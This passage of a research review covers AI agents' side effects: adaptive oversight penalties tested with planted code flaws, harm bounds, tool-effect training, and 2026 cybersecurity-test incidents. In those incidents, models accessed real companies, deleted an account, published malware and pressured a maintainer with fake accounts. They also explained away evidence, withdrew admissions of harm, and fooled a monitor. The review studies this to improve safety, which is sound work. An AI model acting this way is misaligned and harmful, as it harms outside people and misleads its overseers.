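An agent can also control harm without predicting it. The method of Overman and Bayati, Calibrated Collective Oversight, starts from attainable utility preservation but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller AI models. In each round, the agent chooses the action with the highest value of

U(a) − λ · Σ_i |q_i(a) − q_i(baseline)|

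where U is the agent's own score for the action and q_i is the score from overseer i. The baseline is a designated safe action, which also wins any ties. The agent then learns the loss ℓ, a number from 0 to 1 for how bad the outcome was, and updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − r)

Here r is the rate of violations the designer will accept, and η is the step size. With r = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe round lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe rounds cancel one violation, so λ stays level when one round in 20 has a violation.

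Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over T rounds is at most

r + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The proof adds up the updates. The total loss above the target equals the total rise in λ divided by η, and λ can't rise more than one step above λ̄, because at that point the agent chooses the baseline and has no loss. This argument needs no causal graph and no assumptions about how the situations arise, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

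Suppose pressing the greenhouse button is worth 1 more than doing nothing, the overseers' scores for the two differ by 0.5, and every press cuts off the neighbour's water. Then λ̄ is 1/0.5 = 2. If λ starts at 0, the controller presses 22 times in a row before the penalty stops it. It then does nothing for 19 rounds while λ falls back below 2, presses once, and repeats this cycle. Over 1,000 rounds it cuts off the water 70 times, which is within the theorem's limit of 71, but it never learns to leave the button alone.

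In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, with different limits on how much work it could do. The patch with the most work had a 50% chance of containing a planted security flaw. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing only four random files from the project. The patch with the least work was the baseline.

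| Accepted rate of flawed patches | Flawed patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates stayed close to their targets, but meeting them meant giving up most of the possible gain in issues solved. With a 5 per cent target, the method solved only 2.3 per cent more of the issues than the baseline, out of a possible 17 per cent. In another test, the share of issues with a planted flaw jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a 5 per cent target, the method let through 6.1 per cent during the high-flaw period, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2 per cent.

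The method also worked in text games with moral choices. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an unconstrained agent committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5 per cent. A target of 15 per cent reduced this to 12.7 per cent with about the same reward. A target of 5 per cent reduced it to 6.2 per cent but lowered the reward by about a quarter.

Comparing an adaptive penalty with a fixed one shows why the definition of loss matters. In a grid world where wildlife was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter, the agent with the fixed penalty was overcautious in winter and once waited 33 steps in a row. The adaptive agent explored nearly twice as many cells but harmed 55 animals, while the fixed-penalty agent harmed 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because less was at stake in each cell. But the loss recorded only whether a step harmed any animals, so the algorithm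 could not distinguish harming one animal from harming ten.

### Harm that is missing from the hypotheses or the records

The harm bounds assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong with a fair coin and an observer who considers only two hypotheses, that it is biased towards heads or that it is equally biased towards tails. The observer's beliefs keep swinging between the two, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each infinitely often. In the greenhouse the failure might be harder to notice. If the button affects the neighbour's tap but no hypothesis on the list includes that effect, a press can be safe under all of them, and the bound will be too low.

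Calibrated oversight doesn't rely on a list of hypotheses that could be wrong. The overseers don't need to know about the tap, as long as they score pressing differently from doing nothing. But someone has to report the harm afterwards. In the software experiment, the team knew which patches were flawed because it had planted the flaws. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee survives some imperfect feedback. If reports arrive up to D rounds late, the bound rises by D/T, and random errors that average out to zero matter less over time. Errors in a consistent direction don't average out, so if the controller receives reports of only half the violations, a recorded rate of 5 per cent means a true rate of 10 per cent.

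If nobody measures the tap, the recorded loss is always 0 and the method becomes more permissive. If the weight λ starts at 2, it falls by 0.005 each round and the penalty disappears after 400 rounds. The software experiment stopped the weight at zero, but the basic algorithm lets it go negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus for doing something other than the baseline.

A missing gauge has the opposite effect on the harm bounds. Suppose the controller initially considers it equally likely that a press empties the tap or leaves it alone. Without the gauge, its readings can't separate the two hypotheses, so both remain in a sufficiently cautious set after 10,000 presses, and the guardrail still blocks the button.

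Bengio and colleagues apply this to an agent that could tamper with the record of harm. As long as the record is accurate, "harm happened" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so with a small enough α the agent will probably keep both hypotheses. If tampering is harmful under the "harm happened" hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### Too cautious to act, or safe only on average

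A guardrail that considers every danger the evidence has not ruled out may block every action. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems, since simple hypotheses that fit any amount of data might still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest learning from a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the agent asks a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations and applies the answers to similar ones. It eventually performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less and less help.

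Without a mentor, an agent may have no safe way to learn when to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either act, with possibly unlimited losses, or abstain and receive 0. If every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely find out when acting is better than abstaining, and no algorithm can make its average regret shrink to zero. Calibrated oversight avoids constant abstention by loosening its restrictions after every safe round, but this also means it will keep testing how far they can be loosened.

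A rate of 5 per cent is acceptable for brief drops in water pressure but disastrous for burst mains. It permits a catastrophe in the first round, and raising λ afterwards doesn't undo the damage. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside checks on individual actions.

The harm bounds provide such a check, but small risks add up there as well. In the exploding bandit, the agent often died even with a guardrail that used the true hypothesis, when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent chance of exploding. An agent that took that risk in all 25 rounds would die in 93 per cent of episodes. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent over 1,000 presses, the threshold for each press has to be about 1 in 100,000. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 300,000 safe presses to justify that figure from the presses alone,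 so the controller would have to rely mostly on what it already knew about the pipes.

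## Do present AI agents know what their actions change?

Many AI agents are language models that act by calling tools, which are small programs that send an email, move an appointment or run a command. An agent usually knows a tool only by its name and a short description. The recent experiments on such agents test whether an agent uses the information it already has, or could easily get, about what its actions change. None of them tests the formal methods of causal discovery.

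### Tools that declare their effects

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool has a declaration of its effects. A "pure" tool only computes something, a "read" tool looks something up, a "write" tool makes a change the agent can correct later, and a "destructive" tool makes one it can't undo. Sending an email is destructive because the recipients will have read it. The declaration also lists the records the tool reads and writes, so the designers supply the direct targets that a causal discovery algorithm would have to infer. They also decide by hand which changes are irreversible, whereas relative reachability would calculate this from the states the agent could still reach.

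A checking program replays the agent's calls against the declarations. The agent fails a task if it makes a destructive call that the user hasn't confirmed, repeats a write that should happen only once, changes a record without reading it first, or changes anything outside the goal. The agent doesn't normally see the declarations, but its instructions include rules such as asking before any irreversible action.

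Kovalenko and Redchych trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on correct solutions to 2,988 office tasks, mixed with public examples of tool use. Before training, the model completed 53 per cent of 498 new tasks of the same kinds, changed unrelated records in 10 per cent of them and made 94 destructive calls without asking for confirmation. After training, it completed 99 per cent and made no such calls.

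The caution did not carry over to an online shop whose tools the model had never seen. There the trained model completed more tasks than before, but it also made more purchases, cancellations and refunds without asking. It seems to have learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before doing anything irreversible. Kovalenko and Redchych then put the declarations into the tool descriptions and varied the tools' names in a third of the office examples. Unconfirmed destructive calls in the shop fell only from 24 to 19, which could be chance.

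They also tested whether the model could learn from mistakes. They made 7,580 pairs, each containing a good and a bad action for the same situation, and continued training the model in four ways. The control used only more good examples. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the bad action. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does the same but limits how far the probability can fall. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the good action relative to the bad one.

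| Training | Harder office tasks completed | Shop tasks completed | Unconfirmed destructive calls in 547 shop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Good examples | 81.5% | 82.6% | 24 |
| More good examples (control) | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |

DPO made the model more careful, but all three methods that used bad examples lowered its success. Some of the losses occurred because the model avoided correct actions that resembled a penalised mistake. For example, the office training penalised handling items one at a time when a single call would have worked. After unlikelihood training, the model's success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96 to 30 per cent.

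No version of the agent learned to ask when a request was ambiguous. When the user asked to meet someone and two contacts had that first name, the agent had to ask which one the user meant before changing anything, and a lucky guess counted as a failure. Every version scored 0 on these tasks, including the untrained model. One trained version invited the wrong person in 22 of 45 tasks, about as often as random guessing would. The training examples showed the agent asking for missing information, but never asking which of two matching people the user meant. Penalising wrong guesses didn't help, because an example of a wrong guess doesn't show the agent what to do instead. Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the model needs good examples of this kind of question.

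The models in these experiments had at most 4 billion parameters, but larger ones make related mistakes. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a 2026 study in which frontier agents repeated a write in 56 to 74 per cent of episodes when the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. Giving each request a key that let the service detect repeats reduced duplicates from 28 to 4 per cent. This protects the user even if the agent never finds out what its first attempt did.

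### Looking ahead with an accurate simulator

An agent that can't predict an action's effects could try the action in a simulator first. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested nine models that handle both text and images. In four tasks, including moving objects with a robot arm and the box-pushing game *Sokoban*, the models could test a move in a copy of the environment before making it. The copy was accurate, so the models didn't need to estimate a causal model themselves.

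Most models did worse on average with access to the simulator, except those in the GPT-5 family. Access made almost no difference in a second set of tasks, where models answered questions about images and could use a video generator as the simulator. Across the whole study, some models used simulation in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and the larger GPT models used it less than the smaller ones. When models did use it, they often simulated the wrong thing, misread the result or failed to act on it.

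The scores measure completed tasks, not side effects, and GPT-5 has since had several successors. But the experiment shows that an accurate prediction is little use to an agent that doesn't request it or can't use it effectively.

### Mistaking one company for another

In 2026, several models acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents involving Claude models. In each one, the model was instructed to find a secret in a fictional company's computers and told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

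An agent in this position can be mistaken about what it is acting on, misjudge good evidence, or know that it is doing harm and carry on. The incidents include examples of all three, though the three are not always easy to tell apart.

Claude Opus 4.7 was mainly mistaken about what it was acting on. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, downloaded data about the company's users and deleted an account. When Anthropic later questioned it at various points in the incident, the model said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real. But 75 per cent of the time it also said it had permission, and it thought the company was probably taking part in the exercise.

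Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with added information and counted how often the model interacted with the company's website, including when it only read a page.

| Added information | Replays in which the model interacted with the site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

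The company record made no difference because the model already believed the company was real. It lacked the information that it had no permission, and it mostly stopped when it had that information. Better information could therefore prevent this failure, but the model made little effort to get it. Its reasoning included doubts about whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always admitted that nobody had. It could have avoided the mistake by asking one question, as could the office agent with two contacts of the same name.

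An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also treated outsiders' computers as part of its exercise. It had accidentally made its own task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work, so it couldn't choose a no-op. In replays of another incident, Anthropic gave an internal research model a working command for abandoning the task, and the model always used it within four turns of losing contact with its assigned machine.

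### Explaining the evidence away

In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly called its surroundings a simulation.

Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence after only 1 per cent of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time, and otherwise didn't address whether the system was real. The internal research model had a milder form of the same bias. While investigating whether its surroundings were real, it counted 31 per cent of its observations as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh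 copy counted 66 per cent.

More evidence of the same kind would not correct this. Suppose an agent starts with a 5 per cent probability that its surroundings are real, then sees ten independent signs that are each twice as likely in reality as in a simulation. The odds that its surroundings are real should rise from 1:19 to 1,024:19, or about 98 per cent. But if the agent assumes that a good simulation would show the same signs, the probability stays at 5 per cent. Like the greenhouse controller with two models of its spray, the agent cannot tell which hypothesis is right, but here the evidence could distinguish them if the agent interpreted it fairly.

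Mythos 5's stated estimate also depended on how Anthropic asked. The model admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when Anthropic described the question as private, and 13 per cent of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7 per cent. Once, it lowered its estimate from 5 per cent to between 1 and 2 per cent without new evidence.

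Better estimates could prevent part of this failure if they came from something other than the acting agent. The fresh copies interpreted the evidence much better than the original had. But one of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A separate judge would probably do better if it saw the evidence without the agent's explanation.

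### Knowing and carrying on

An accurate estimate of side effects helps only if it affects what the agent does. In one replay experiment, Anthropic added strong signs that Mythos 5's surroundings were real just before the model committed to publishing the software. The share of replays in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that its surroundings might be real rose from 11 to 88 per cent. The model still continued with its plan in about 45 per cent of replays, as often as without the added signs.

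A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) led to a closer study of this gap. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

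Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this case with simulated tools. They started each replay just before the model submitted the code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to suggest or state that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it whether the attack would do harm and whether it was within the scope of the task.

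After about four edits that added information about the victim, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with 16 edits, it kept attacking in every replay. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models in the experiment, all except Claude Opus 5.5, often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

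Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm. Some models may therefore have recognised the harm only when asked, so it may be too strong to say that the models knew and didn't care. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that alignment training carries over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the training information needed to test this.

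Anthropic's replays were somewhat more encouraging. A single line stating unambiguously that a system was on the public internet always stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its software there, although in 22 per cent of replays the model looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. Where the information appeared may explain some of the difference between Anthropic's and AISI's results. Anthropic put its line in the latest output the model had read, while AISI edited a summary of earlier work. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

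Better estimates of side effects won't make an agent avoid harm if its objective gives harm no weight. An agent that estimates a 5 per cent chance of harming a real victim, and whose objective counts that harm, should continue only if finishing its task is worth more than a twentieth of the damage. If the objective ignores the damage, as it does for a greenhouse controller rewarded only for growth, raising the estimate to 100 per cent doesn't change the decision. Such an agent needs a different objective, a prohibition it reliably follows, or an environment in which it can't reach the victim.

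### How common is this?

To find out whether the AISI incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and tested eight models. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and, when a model didn't try, recorded the main reason it gave.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
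|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, mostly because it expected the attack to be impractical, so it might behave worse if attacking were easier. The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of their alignment. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

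GPT-6 Astra is also difficult to assess, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that its tools were returning made-up results. Its attacks still broke the limits of the task, but they don't show whether it would attack people it believed to be real.
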